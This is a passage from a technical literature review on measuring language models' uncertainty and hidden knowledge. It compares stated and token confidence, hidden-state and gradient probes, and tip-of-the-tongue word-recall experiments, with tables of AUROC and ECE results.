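| Correctness rule | the rule for marking answers, and the answer format |
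| Metrics | a ranking measure such as AUROC as well as ECE |
| Estimator | the method of computing ECE, and its bins |
| Uncertainty | paired intervals for the gap, with a winner only where the intervals in both contexts exclude zero |
| Supplied answer | the source and exact wording of any answer given to the model to rate |

Changing how ECE is computed moved the gap by at most 0.027 on average. Marking answers by exact match, instead of also accepting a longer or shorter version of the right answer, moved the ECE gap by 0.181 in the bare context but by only 0.005 in the guess slot. Stricter marking lowers accuracy, which brings it closer to the low token confidence of the bare context and further from stated confidence. In the guess slot, both kinds of confidence were already higher than accuracy, so stricter marking worsened both ECEs by similar amounts.

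The rule about the scored answer prevents an error that can make token confidence look better than it is. If a researcher uses the probability of the answer in the key instead of that of the model's own answer, AUROC in the guess slot rises from 0.757 to 0.783. But finding that probability requires knowing the right answer, so nobody could use it to detect gaps in practice.

Kim and Kang conclude that no context is neutral. They recommend measuring token confidence, and setting any threshold for it, under the prompt that will be used in practice. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every evaluation to specify which confidence signal it uses, and they count hedging and refusals as another kind of signal. Users rely on hedging, refusals and stated confidence, while token probabilities matter more to developers and to systems that decide when to answer.

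### Winners in other evaluations

Other recent evaluations cover more methods, but none identifies one method as best for every task. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, tested token confidence, stated confidence, agreement among samples and a hybrid. Wang and Zhang tested only methods that work without token probabilities. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, applied 27 methods to medical diagnosis. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares stated and token confidence in English and African languages.

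| Evaluation | Protocol | Best at ranking right above wrong | Best calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobelsberger and colleagues | one 3B Llama model, four question sets | token confidence on maths, a tie with the hybrid on trivia, the hybrid on the other two | the hybrid on two sets, sampled stated confidence and sample agreement on one each |
| Wang and Zhang, open questions | four models, three question sets | stated confidence combined across several prompts | stated confidence over several candidate answers, averaged over five samples |
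| Wang and Zhang, multiple choice | four models, one question set | methods that examine every option | stated confidence over all the options, averaged over five samples |
| Ren and colleagues | Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1, open diagnosis, three case sets | stated confidence on two sets, sample agreement on one | not measured by ECE |
| *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* | seven models, MMLU questions in English and African languages | token confidence | token confidence in African languages, a tie in English |

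Hobelsberger and colleagues report what looks like the strongest evidence for token confidence. On school maths problems, token confidence had an AUROC of 0.838, against 0.548 for a single stated figure. The model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but it got 65% of the problems right. Unlike in Kim and Kang's experiment, however, the two methods scored different answers. On trivia questions, accuracy was 50% for the answers with a single stated confidence and 61% for those with token confidence. The difference in answers seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one in maths. The calibration figures are weaker evidence, because Hobelsberger and colleagues rescaled the token scores in each dataset to run from 0 to 1 before computing ECE.

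Whether stated confidence beats agreement among samples depends on how the stated figure is obtained. On Wang and Zhang's open questions, a single figure given after some reasoning had an average AUROC of 0.72, below the 0.78 of the best methods based on sample agreement. Asking the model to divide its confidence among several candidate answers raised the AUROC to 0.77, and averaging over five samples raised it to 0.825. This is almost equal to the 0.826 of the best method, which uses prompts that urge the model to be more or less cautious. Differences in prompting may also explain the conflict between Tian's and Xiong's results, since some of the best results of Tian and colleagues came from prompts that asked for several guesses.

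On multiple-choice questions, two methods had the highest AUROC, about 0.86. One has the model explain every option before comparing them. The other combines sample agreement with a test that replaces the model's choice with "all other options are wrong" and checks whether the model returns to its original answer. This test resembles NOTA, but it is repeated to produce a graded score instead of one verdict.

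Averaging token probabilities can hide a model's uncertainty about a medical term. Ren and colleagues give the example of a wrong diagnosis, "Anticholinergic Toxicity", which the model splits into five tokens. The model was very unsure of the first token, "Ant", but almost certain of the rest once it had produced that one. The average was a fairly high 0.754, even though the first token was largely a guess. Performance also varied sharply between datasets. With the same Llama model, the entropy of the token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.766 on exam cases and 0.501 on simulated consultations. Each dataset contained only 171 to 231 cases, so small differences between methods mean little.

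*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* comes closest to Kim and Kang's concern with the answer itself. On the African-language questions, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.561 and token confidence had an ECE of 0.429. The two prompts led to the same option on only 73% of the questions, but stated confidence still had the higher error on those questions. Changed answers therefore cannot fully explain the gap, but the difference between the prompts may still contribute to it.

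Many of these tests used small or older models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the Brier score to evaluate the stated confidence of 15 frontier models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a calibrated random baseline despite reasonable accuracy. Overconfidence can cause this. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time but always states 95% confidence has a Brier score of 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always stating 50%. Because the benchmark does not use token probabilities, it can include closed models but cannot show whether token confidence would have done better.

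## What hidden states show that answers do not

Stated confidence and token confidence both come from a model's output. A hidden-state classifier uses the activations that produce the output, so it may detect information that the output leaves out. Luan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared all three methods on the same questions in *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*. (Titles in this literature often use "probe" for hidden-state classifiers alone.) They scored each method by the area under the precision–recall curve, a ranking measure with a maximum of 1. For an 8B Llama model on PopQA, whose questions are often about obscure entities, stated confidence scored 0.21, token confidence 0.27 and a standard hidden-state classifier 0.61. On MMLU, the scores were 0.54, 0.57 and 0.79. With the older Falcon-7B on MMLU, all three scored between 0.24 and 0.25, probably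 because the model was guessing and there was nothing to detect.

The comparison is not quite even, because only the classifier learned from labelled questions. Its advantage could come from the model's knowledge of the answer or from what the classifier learned about the questions.

### Training a classifier

M R Bhandari and colleagues (2026) follow a typical procedure in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. They took three chat models with 2 to 3 billion parameters and sampled up to 32 different answers to each of 20,000 trivia questions. They labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the answer key, and recorded the hidden states at its last token. They trained a separate classifier for every layer from the tenth upwards, then used another 2,000 questions to choose the best layer and 2,000 more for the final test. No question appeared in more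 than one set. Choosing the layer on the test questions would have inflated the score, because the layer that scores highest on a set of questions does so partly by chance.

The choice of token determines what the classifier can learn. At the end of the question, it can only predict whether the model will answer correctly, while at the end of the answer it can predict whether that particular answer is correct, but may also pick up the answer's length and style. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that such surface features can be enough to predict correctness. When small models wrote conclusions to logical arguments, ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.870, compared with 0.856 for hidden-state classifiers. The models often failed by writing fragments, which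 can be recognized from the text alone.

A high score on new questions shows that the hidden states contain decodable information about correctness, but not that the model uses this information when it answers. For example, a hidden state might reveal how many words a question has even if the count plays no part in the answer. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) cites several earlier studies that make this distinction. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers have to remove or change it inside the model and check whether the output changes.

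### Ruling out topic and difficulty

A classifier that reads only the question, as Embedding does in Feng and colleagues' version, may simply learn which topics a model is bad at. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) measured this effect in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, using a separate text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters. A classifier uses the encoder's representation of the question to predict whether Llama-3-8B will answer correctly, without any information from Llama.

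The test used ParaRel, a set of factual questions, first with the same topics in the training and test questions and then with different topics. The table shows the AUROCs.

| Method | Same topics | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Question-only encoder | 0.826 | 0.576 |
| Hidden-state classifier | 0.888 | 0.703 |
| Token confidence, with an instruction to answer in one word | 0.692 | 0.731 |
| Classifier and that confidence combined | 0.890 | 0.761 |

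Most of the classifier's 0.888 could be obtained from the question alone, which is a serious concern for Embedding. On new topics, the classifier did slightly worse than a simple token probability. Token confidence depended heavily on the instruction, though, and had an AUROC of only 0.595 without it. Kim and Kang found a similar benefit from asking for a short guess.

Seo and colleagues subtract the encoder's score from the classifier's to estimate how much comes from the model. The difference grew from 0.06 to 0.13 when the topics changed, and they conclude that the classifier made more use of the model's own state. But a classifier has less room to improve on 0.826 than on 0.576. Garg proposes a correction for this problem, which divides the improvement by the room available:

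$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor is the score that simple features of the input can achieve, and the ceiling is the best possible score given all the input. Garg developed the formula for a different measure of fit. Applied to these AUROCs with a ceiling of 1, it gives a share of 35% with the same topics and 30% with different ones. For a 70B Llama, the share rises from 22% to 33%. The classifiers seem to use some information from the model, but there is no consistent sign that they use more when the topics change.

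Bhandari and colleagues instead tried to remove shortcuts by changing the labels. They put the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the classifier to predict whether that word was appropriate. Right and wrong answers were each followed by "True" half the time, so an answer's length alone could not reveal the label. But if short answers are usually right, a classifier can combine length with the added word, learning that "True" usually fits after a short answer and "False" usually doesn't. Their best classifiers were non-linear networks, which can learn such combinations, so this control is weaker than they suggest.

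### From one dataset to another

A classifier that has learned a general sign of correctness should also work on datasets it was not trained on. Bhandari and colleagues tested their classifiers on two such datasets, PopQA and HaluEval. The classifiers with "True" and "False" labels had AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.74 and beat ordinary right-or-wrong classifiers in five of six comparisons. On the original trivia questions, the ordinary classifiers had done better for two of the three models. These results fit the idea that the ordinary classifiers relied on features specific to the trivia set, but the two kinds of classifier also read different tokens, so the difference in performance may not be due to the labels.

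In other studies, how well classifiers work on new tasks or datasets varies widely. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that linear classifiers generally fail on new tasks. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares classifiers with a baseline that always predicts the more common outcome. Classifiers for a Llama model beat this baseline by 18.9 percentage points on their own datasets and 15.2 on others. On average, classifiers for a Gemma model and a Qwen model did worse than the baseline on other datasets.

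Transfer seems to work best when the questions are difficult for similar reasons. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found good transfer in both directions between school maths and olympiad problems. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), classifiers that detect unanswerable questions had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.97 when trained on one maths dataset and tested on another. Classifiers trained on the SelfAware dataset scored about 0.995 on it but only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the maths datasets. SelfAware includes questions like "What is a happy life?" Seo and colleagues point out that nobody can settle such questions, however much they know. A classifier can probably recognise them without detecting any gap in the model's knowledge.

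Some classifiers even rank new examples backwards. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a classifier trained on one kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on a collection of other true and false statements. Training on every kind of example gave high scores on all of them, but this does not test transfer, because the classifier had already seen each kind. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) provides better evidence by training on several datasets and testing on one left out. For Qwen2-7B, this raised the AUROC by 31 points on one dataset and 28 on another, compared with training on a single dataset.

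Zhao and colleagues trained the Embedding probe separately on held-out questions from each dataset, so their consistency scores do not show whether a probe trained on one dataset works on another. Someone using the probe on a mixture of real questions would need to train it on questions of the same kinds.

### Using gradients instead

In *GRADE*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that hidden states contain too much irrelevant information. In one of their examples, adding a retrieved document to the prompt clearly changed the hidden states, but those for right and wrong answers remained mixed together. Their method instead uses *gradients*, which measure how a small change in each parameter would affect a chosen quantity called the loss. Training uses gradients to adjust the parameters, but GRADE computes them without changing the model.

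One version runs before the model answers, with the entropy of its next-token probabilities as the loss. The other runs afterwards, and its loss is lower the more probable the model finds its own answer. For one weight matrix in each layer, the gradient is

$$\mathbf{g} = \boldsymbol{\Delta}^{\top} \mathbf{h}$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ contains the layer's internal activations, with one row per token, and $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ shows how the loss responds to the layer's output. Each row of $\mathbf{g}$ is therefore a weighted sum of the activations, so the gradient can only vary in directions that the activations already span.

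GRADE estimates how many of these directions the gradient effectively uses. It computes a list of strengths $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots \geq \lambda_n$ for the directions and takes the *stable rank*. In the version that runs before the answer, this is

$$\text{srank} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_1}$$

A matrix with strengths of 4, 2, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 2, while one with four equal strengths has a stable rank of 4. GRADE divides the gradient's stable rank by that of the activations, which makes the result less dependent on input length. In one test, the correlation with length was 0.59 for the rank of the activations and 0.18 for the ratio. A small neural network then uses the ratios from all layers to predict whether the model can answer the question.

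Wang and colleagues interpret the ratio as the share of activated knowledge that would need updating, which seems too strong. Neither loss uses the correct answer, so the gradient indicates how to make the model more confident in its output, whether or not that output is correct. The ratios themselves also do not clearly separate answerable from unanswerable questions, so the network has to learn from labelled examples how their pattern across layers differs between the two.

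On real search queries, the version of the method that runs before the model answers had an AUROC of 0.888 for an 8B Llama, compared with 0.793 for Align-P, a hidden-state classifier. But the labels make the task somewhat easier than usual, because Wang and colleagues dropped questions of intermediate difficulty. For most datasets, they counted a question as answerable if at least 80% of the sampled answers were right and unanswerable if at most 20% were, and left out the rest.

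Their paraphrase test deals with a problem in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, where changing a prompt could also change whether the answer was right. Another language model reworded each question, and Wang and colleagues kept only the pairs for which the answer was right both times or wrong both times. They then calculated the relative change in the detector's accuracy:

$$\frac{|\text{Acc}_{\text{reworded}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{original}}|}{\text{Acc}_{\text{original}}}$$

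On trivia questions, Align-P's accuracy changed by 15.8%, while the accuracy of the two GRADE versions changed by 5.2% and 6.1%. On MMLU, the changes were 11.9% for Align-P and 2.6% and 0.4% for GRADE. On search queries, however, the GRADE version that runs after the answer was less stable than Align-P, changing by 9.6% compared with 7.5%.

Keeping correctness fixed improves the test, but accuracy, like Abstain F1, can stay the same even if individual verdicts reverse. A detector that is right on 800 of 1,000 questions under each wording could be wrong about a different 200 each time, reversing 400 verdicts. The test shows that GRADE's accuracy is fairly stable under rewording, but does not establish same-probe consistency.

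Wang and colleagues also tested 500 questions on which the model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. GRADE rejected 72.6% of these answers and Align-P rejected 67.5%, while a method based on agreement between samples rejected none. This supports the idea that internal signals can reveal errors that repeated sampling misses. But every answer in the set was wrong, so a detector that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

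### Ranking answers to the same question

Gekhman and colleagues avoid the problem of topic and difficulty, because their measure of knowledge, the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher, compares answers to the same question. Let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a right answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$ to question $q$, and let $S$ be any method of scoring answers. The measure is then

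$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a, \tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\big(S(q, a) > S(q, \tilde{a})\big)$$

The full definition averages this over all wordings of the question. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if a score based on its internal activations gives a clearly higher average than every score based on its token probabilities.

One of their examples is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table shows how three methods scored six answers from Gemma 2 9B.

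| Answer | Correct? | Probability of the answer | Probability of "True" | Hidden-state classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | **3 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

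The classifier ranks every pair correctly, so Gemma counts as fully knowing the answer by this measure. But a probe that applied a threshold of 0.5 to the same scores would reject all six answers, including both correct ones.

The experiment covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each question had up to 1,000 different sampled answers, plus the one from the answer key. Gekhman and colleagues trained the classifier mainly on questions that the model could answer. They paired the model's right answer with a wrong one sampled at high temperature, so that the classifier would learn to tell right answers from wrong ones rather than recognise familiar questions. They also removed overlaps between training and test facts. For example, a marriage covered by a training question could not also appear in a test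 question.

The classifier measured more knowledge than any output-based score for all three models and all four question types. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best output-based score, which was always the probability of "True". A gap of that size would be, for example, a $K$ of 0.70 instead of 0.50. The average gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

This is strong evidence that activations can contain information about an answer that common output scores miss. The size of the gap is less certain because the experiment tested only three output-based scores, while the definition covers every possible one. Each question also had only one wording, and a better prompt might have narrowed the gap. The classifier was trained on 2,000 labelled questions of the same four types, while the other scores used none.

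### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues found a more extreme gap between activations and answers in a task that does not require recalling facts. A model receives some premises and a possible conclusion, and answers YES or NO to whether the conclusion follows. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The others each differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not".

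Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered YES every time and so scored exactly 50%. A linear classifier trained on its activations judged 89.8% of the conclusions correctly, with an AUROC of 0.964. Villuri and colleagues trained the classifier on arguments with 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure, so it could not succeed by memorising structures.

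Some of the signal came from the conclusions alone, because a false conclusion often sounds odd. Without the premises, the AUROC was still 0.817. But when the change only swapped the roles of things in a sentence, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the activations did contain information about whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

Much of this information also reached the output. Before a model converts its scores for possible tokens into probabilities, the difference between the scores for YES and NO, the *margin*, determines which of the two it picks. The margin had an AUROC of 0.887, so it was usually higher for valid conclusions. But it was above zero for all 1,200, and its average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Moving the cut-off from zero to about 2.9, a value fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting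 four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. They moved the average margin close to zero and left the ranking largely intact. (A similar shift might explain why one worked example made MoreInfo answer "No" so often in Zhao and colleagues' tests.)

Larger models had less to gain from a new cut-off:

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy of its answers | Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the classifier |
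|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50.0% | 81.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4B | 93.2% | 92.7% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8B | 84.8% | 94.2% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B one because 113 of its replies contained neither YES nor NO. Reading the margin directly avoided that problem.

Recalibration closes most of the gap when the margin ranks the conclusions well and only the cut-off is wrong, but it fails when the ranking is wrong. When the 4B model had to answer with the arbitrary letters A and B, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 under one order of the options, which means it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. In another task, the 0.6B model judged where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. For short paths, the margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the classifier 0.704, so the activations contained some information that the margin lacked. For longer paths,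 both were close to chance, and there was little for any method to recover. A cut-off that works for one prompt may also fail for another, because a different wording can shift the margin by a different amount.

A misplaced cut-off cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because $K$, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores.

### When self-reports carry no signal

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether eight open models could report changes to their own activations. Ferrara altered the activations while the models processed ordinary benchmark questions, left them unchanged in control runs, and asked the models whether anything about their computation had changed. Their answers were no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5007. In the two models with carefully calibrated alterations, linear classifiers on the activations detected the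 alterations with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. The test shows that information can be easy to decode from activations and still be missing from a model's report, though it concerns artificial changes rather than knowledge of facts. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) found a similar gap in the newer Qwen3.5 models, where classifiers could decode correct answers that normal output scoring missed.

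Despite these failures, the information may still be accessible to whatever produces the report. One of Ferrara's models, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer in every usable trial, much like the model that always answered YES. But its stated confidence in that answer was lower after a real alteration and separated real from control runs with an AUROC of 0.647, a weak signal that the yes-or-no format had hidden. One model trained to report this type of alteration did so almost perfectly, even when the alteration pushed its activations in directions not used in training.

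A fair test of self-report should check the format of the replies, read the probabilities behind them where possible, and fit a cut-off before concluding that the replies carry no signal. SelfRef does none of this and uses only the choice between "True" and "False".

Successful reports also need controls. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which models seemed to predict labels derived from their own hidden states. Classifiers given only the input did as well or better. When the labels no longer matched the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. A model that states low confidence about the Port Ellery lighthouse may likewise be responding to the subject's obscurity, which a different model could judge from the question alone.

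## When a model recognises an answer it cannot produce

The six probes that Zhao and colleagues compared all start from a multiple-choice question, so the model only has to recognise the right answer. An open-ended question is usually harder because the model has to produce the answer itself. If a model can recognise an answer but not produce it, a multiple-choice probe could accept a question that an open-ended probe rejects, and both results could be correct.

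People are familiar with this from having a word on the tip of the tongue. They cannot recall the word, but they would recognise it on sight and can often guess its first letter. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, tested whether language models have anything similar. (They are a different team from Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, who measured how rewording a prompt affects confidence scores.)

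### Twenty-one attempts at a word

The test gives a model a definition and asks for the word. Xia and colleagues took 1,503 English and 903 Chinese words from dictionaries, leaving out proper nouns and definitions that gave away part of the answer. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the models in the test, reworded the definitions so that no model could answer by completing a dictionary entry it had seen in training. It also listed acceptable answers for each definition.

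The experiment tested six models: four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. Each model attempted every word 21 times, once with greedy decoding and 20 times with sampling, and failed a word only if none of the attempts contained an acceptable answer. A model that failed a word may still be able to produce it. If it does so with probability $p$ on each sample, the chance of missing the word in all 20 samples is $(1-p)^{20}$, which is about 5% when $p$ is 0.14.

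Xia and colleagues then gave the models each definition with four words to choose from. Where possible, one wrong option was spelled like the right word, one had an overlapping definition, and one was about as common and as long as the right word. They rotated the options so that the right word appeared once in each position. They counted a word as recognised if the model picked it at least three times out of four, and as not recognised if the model picked it at most once. They left out words picked exactly twice.

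One definition described the belief that countries should conduct their foreign relations on their own, without consulting others. The right word is "unilateralism".

| What Qwen2.5-72B was given | Its answers |
|---|---|
| The definition, 21 attempts | "isolationism" every time |
| The definition and four options, in four orders | "unilateralism" every time |
| The definition and the letter u, 20 samples | "unilateralism" every time |
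| The definition and a wrong letter, 20 samples | never "unilateralism" |
| The definition alone again, 20 new samples | never "unilateralism" |

Under the usage reading, this word is a gap when the question is open-ended but not when it is multiple-choice. A probe based on agreement between samples would accept "isolationism", since all 21 answers match. Asking the model directly did not help much either. When the prompt let it reply "TOT" (tip of the tongue) for a word it felt it knew but could not retrieve, it answered "isolationism" again. When told this was wrong, it replied that it did not know the word.

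### How much recognition proves

The models failed to name 15–29% of the English words and 57–72% of the Chinese ones. The two sets of words came from different sources and differed in difficulty, so the gap does not measure how much better the models know English. Among the words the models failed to name, recognised words outnumbered unrecognised ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese. Larger models failed less often, but the ratio did not rise or fall steadily with size.

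These ratios depend heavily on how strict the recognition test is.

| Requirement for recognition | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the word from the original options | 11.2 to 1 | 4.9 to 1 |
| Picking it from options that all overlap with the definition | 5.7 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |
| Also defining the word correctly (four models) | 3.9 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| The same, with every unclear or mixed result counted as unrecognised | 1.7 to 1 | 0.65 to 1 |

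Under the harshest count, which Xia and colleagues call intentionally punitive, recognised words are still the majority in English but not in Chinese.

A bigger problem is that a model can pass a four-option test without knowing the word, by choosing whichever option fits the definition best. To test this, Xia and colleagues replaced the right word with a decoy, a real word that fitted the definition fairly well but was wrong. Models consistently chose the decoy in 28–41% of cases. When the right word was available, they chose it 48–61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy, so elimination cannot easily explain all of their success. But nobody can tell from a single correct answer whether the model knew the word or ruled out the others.

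Rotating the options does little to prevent lucky guesses. On 96% of the English failures, the model picked the same word in at least three of the four orders. A model that picks one word at random and repeats it in every order will pass about a quarter of the time, just as it would with a single question. The models passed 89% of the time, so luck was not the main reason, but four consistent answers are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be.

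### What a first letter adds

Xia and colleagues therefore relied mainly on a test with no answer options. After a model had failed 21 times, they gave it the first letter of the English word or the first character of the Chinese word, and sampled 20 more answers. The models would have produced some words in 20 more attempts even without a hint, so the researchers also ran a matched retry that repeated the original prompt. The table shows how often the models produced the right word.

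| Condition | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Matched retry without a hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The correct hint added 50 points in English and 30 in Chinese. The wrong hint reduced success below that of the retry, so extra prompting alone does not explain the improvement. Ambiguous definitions do not explain it either, because the gain was again about 50 points on the English words that human annotators confirmed as the only good answer.

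Another control used invented words with their own definitions. Given the first letter or character, models produced the invented word in none of 1,600 English cases and one of 1,596 Chinese cases, so they were evidently not just assembling plausible strings of letters. However, the prompt asked for a real word, so this result is not very surprising.

The hint could work in two ways. In retrieval, the model has already linked the definition to "unilateralism", and the letter helps it produce the word. In constrained search, the model has not made that link before and looks among words that begin with u for one that fits, as someone doing a crossword might. Both explanations predict that a wrong letter will reduce accuracy and that the model will not invent words.

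The best test between the two explanations compares the right word with a decoy that fits the definition about equally well. If a model were only searching for the best fit, it should produce both words equally often when given their first letters. In English, models produced the right word 62% of the time and the decoy 33%. This difference favours retrieval, but it rests on only 44 definitions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 8 to 48 points. In Chinese, the difference was about one point. The right word might also have an advantage that the measure of fit doesn't capture, such as being more common. Xia and colleagues leave the question open, which seems right.

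Either explanation counts against a knowledge gap under the modelling reading, which allows for inference. Under the usage reading, the word is still a gap under both explanations, because people who ask for a word rarely know its first letter.

With the hint, the models also produced many of the words they had failed to recognise, 49% in English and 25% in Chinese, compared with 63% and 36% of the words they had recognised. Failing a multiple-choice question is therefore poor evidence that a model has stored nothing about the answer.

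### Which failures the signals can detect

Xia and colleagues also tested whether common confidence signals could detect these failures. They compared the entropy of the 20 sampled answers, the probability of "True" when the model judged its own answer, and a hidden-state classifier. They added a *feeling of knowing* measure. Before the model tried to name the word, they asked it to predict whether it could pick the word out of four options. They recorded this prediction as a stated rating from 0 to 100 and as the probability of answering "Yes" to a yes-or-no question.

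The table covers four models in both languages. The first column of figures gives the AUROC for separating words a model failed to name from words it named. The second gives the AUROC for separating failed words that the model recognised from failed words that it did not.

| Signal | Failed or named | Recognised or unrecognised |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of sampled answers | 0.73–0.81 | 0.46–0.66 |
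| Probability of "True" | 0.72–0.84 | 0.47–0.61 |
| Hidden-state classifier | 0.58–0.72 | 0.49–0.62 |
| Feeling of knowing, probability of "Yes" | 0.52–0.70 | above chance in three of eight settings |
| Feeling of knowing, stated rating | 0.50–0.59 | 0.48–0.56 |

Entropy and the probability of "True" detect naming failures fairly well, but no signal reliably shows whether the model would recognise the missing word. This is partly because the sample is small, since each model failed to recognise only 18 to 41 English words.

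The stated rating did poorly, but it is not a fair test of stated confidence in general because, unlike AskCal's figure, it concerns a recognition test the model has yet to take. Its failure to predict naming is therefore unsurprising, but it is more damaging that the rating did no better at predicting recognition, which the prompt asked about.

Replies of "TOT" were equally uninformative. After a wrong answer, they were about as likely for words the model could recognise as for words it could not (odds ratio 1.06, where 1 means no difference). In a wider comparison of 14 models, Gemma-3-27B replied "TOT" for 4 of the 1,503 English words and Mistral-7B for 1,468. A difference that large reflects how developers trained the models to talk more than it reflects what the models know.

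The best predictor of whether a model would fail on a word was the share of the other five models that failed on it. This share had an AUROC of 0.86–0.93, higher than any hidden-state classifier. The comparison is uneven because determining whether the other models failed requires the right answer, and the classifier works without it. Still, the result shows that the models mostly fail on the same words, so a classifier can do fairly well by detecting which words are hard for all of them.

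*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) supports this with a more even comparison between Qwen2.5-72B and a 70B Llama model. Each model learned to predict both its own correctness and the other's on MMLU. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did when the models were given the answers, and about as well when they were given only the questions. The comparison did not show the small advantage that Kadavath and colleagues found for models predicting their own successes.

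### Recall of facts

The first-letter test did not give the same result on factual questions. Xia and colleagues ran it on 300 questions about capital cities, chemical elements and products of two-digit numbers. When a model had failed a question but recognised the answer, the correct hint led it to produce that answer 2.0% of the time, compared with 1.3% for a wrong hint. The four models each failed 96 to 101 of the 300 questions despite their very different sizes, so the failures may have had more to do with the type of question than with missing knowledge.

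Calderon and colleagues provide better evidence. They distinguish encoding a fact from knowing it, and tested 13 models for both on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested encoding in two ways, by giving the model the original text preceding each fact, and knowledge in four ways, by asking questions without that text. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% directly. They conclude that recall, not storage, is now the bottleneck.

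Their definitions exaggerate the difference. A model encodes a fact if it passes either of two tests, but knows it only if it passes all four. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. It would encode 99% of the facts but know only 66%, even though recall was no harder than completing the original text. Real results for the same fact are not independent, which makes this effect smaller, but it probably accounts for some of the gap.

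The results for reversed questions are more convincing because the same rule applies to both sides of the comparison. A model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Without answer options, GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it had encoded when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. With four options, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about as hard for the other four. If the models had learned the link in only one direction, adding options should not have removed the disadvantage of reversed questions.

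Some of the options were easy to rule out, though. One question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the wrong answers is "Friends Again". Flaws like this could make reversed questions look easier than they are.

Letting a model reason before answering helps it recall facts, much as the first letter helped with words. In models trained to reason, this recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, and less than 20% of those they had not encoded. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning helped even when it contained no information. On one set of hard questions, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 21% without reasoning and 26% when its reasoning was replaced with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Reasoning that recalled related facts helped more. A probe that measures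 confidence before the model reasons may therefore detect a gap that reasoning would close.

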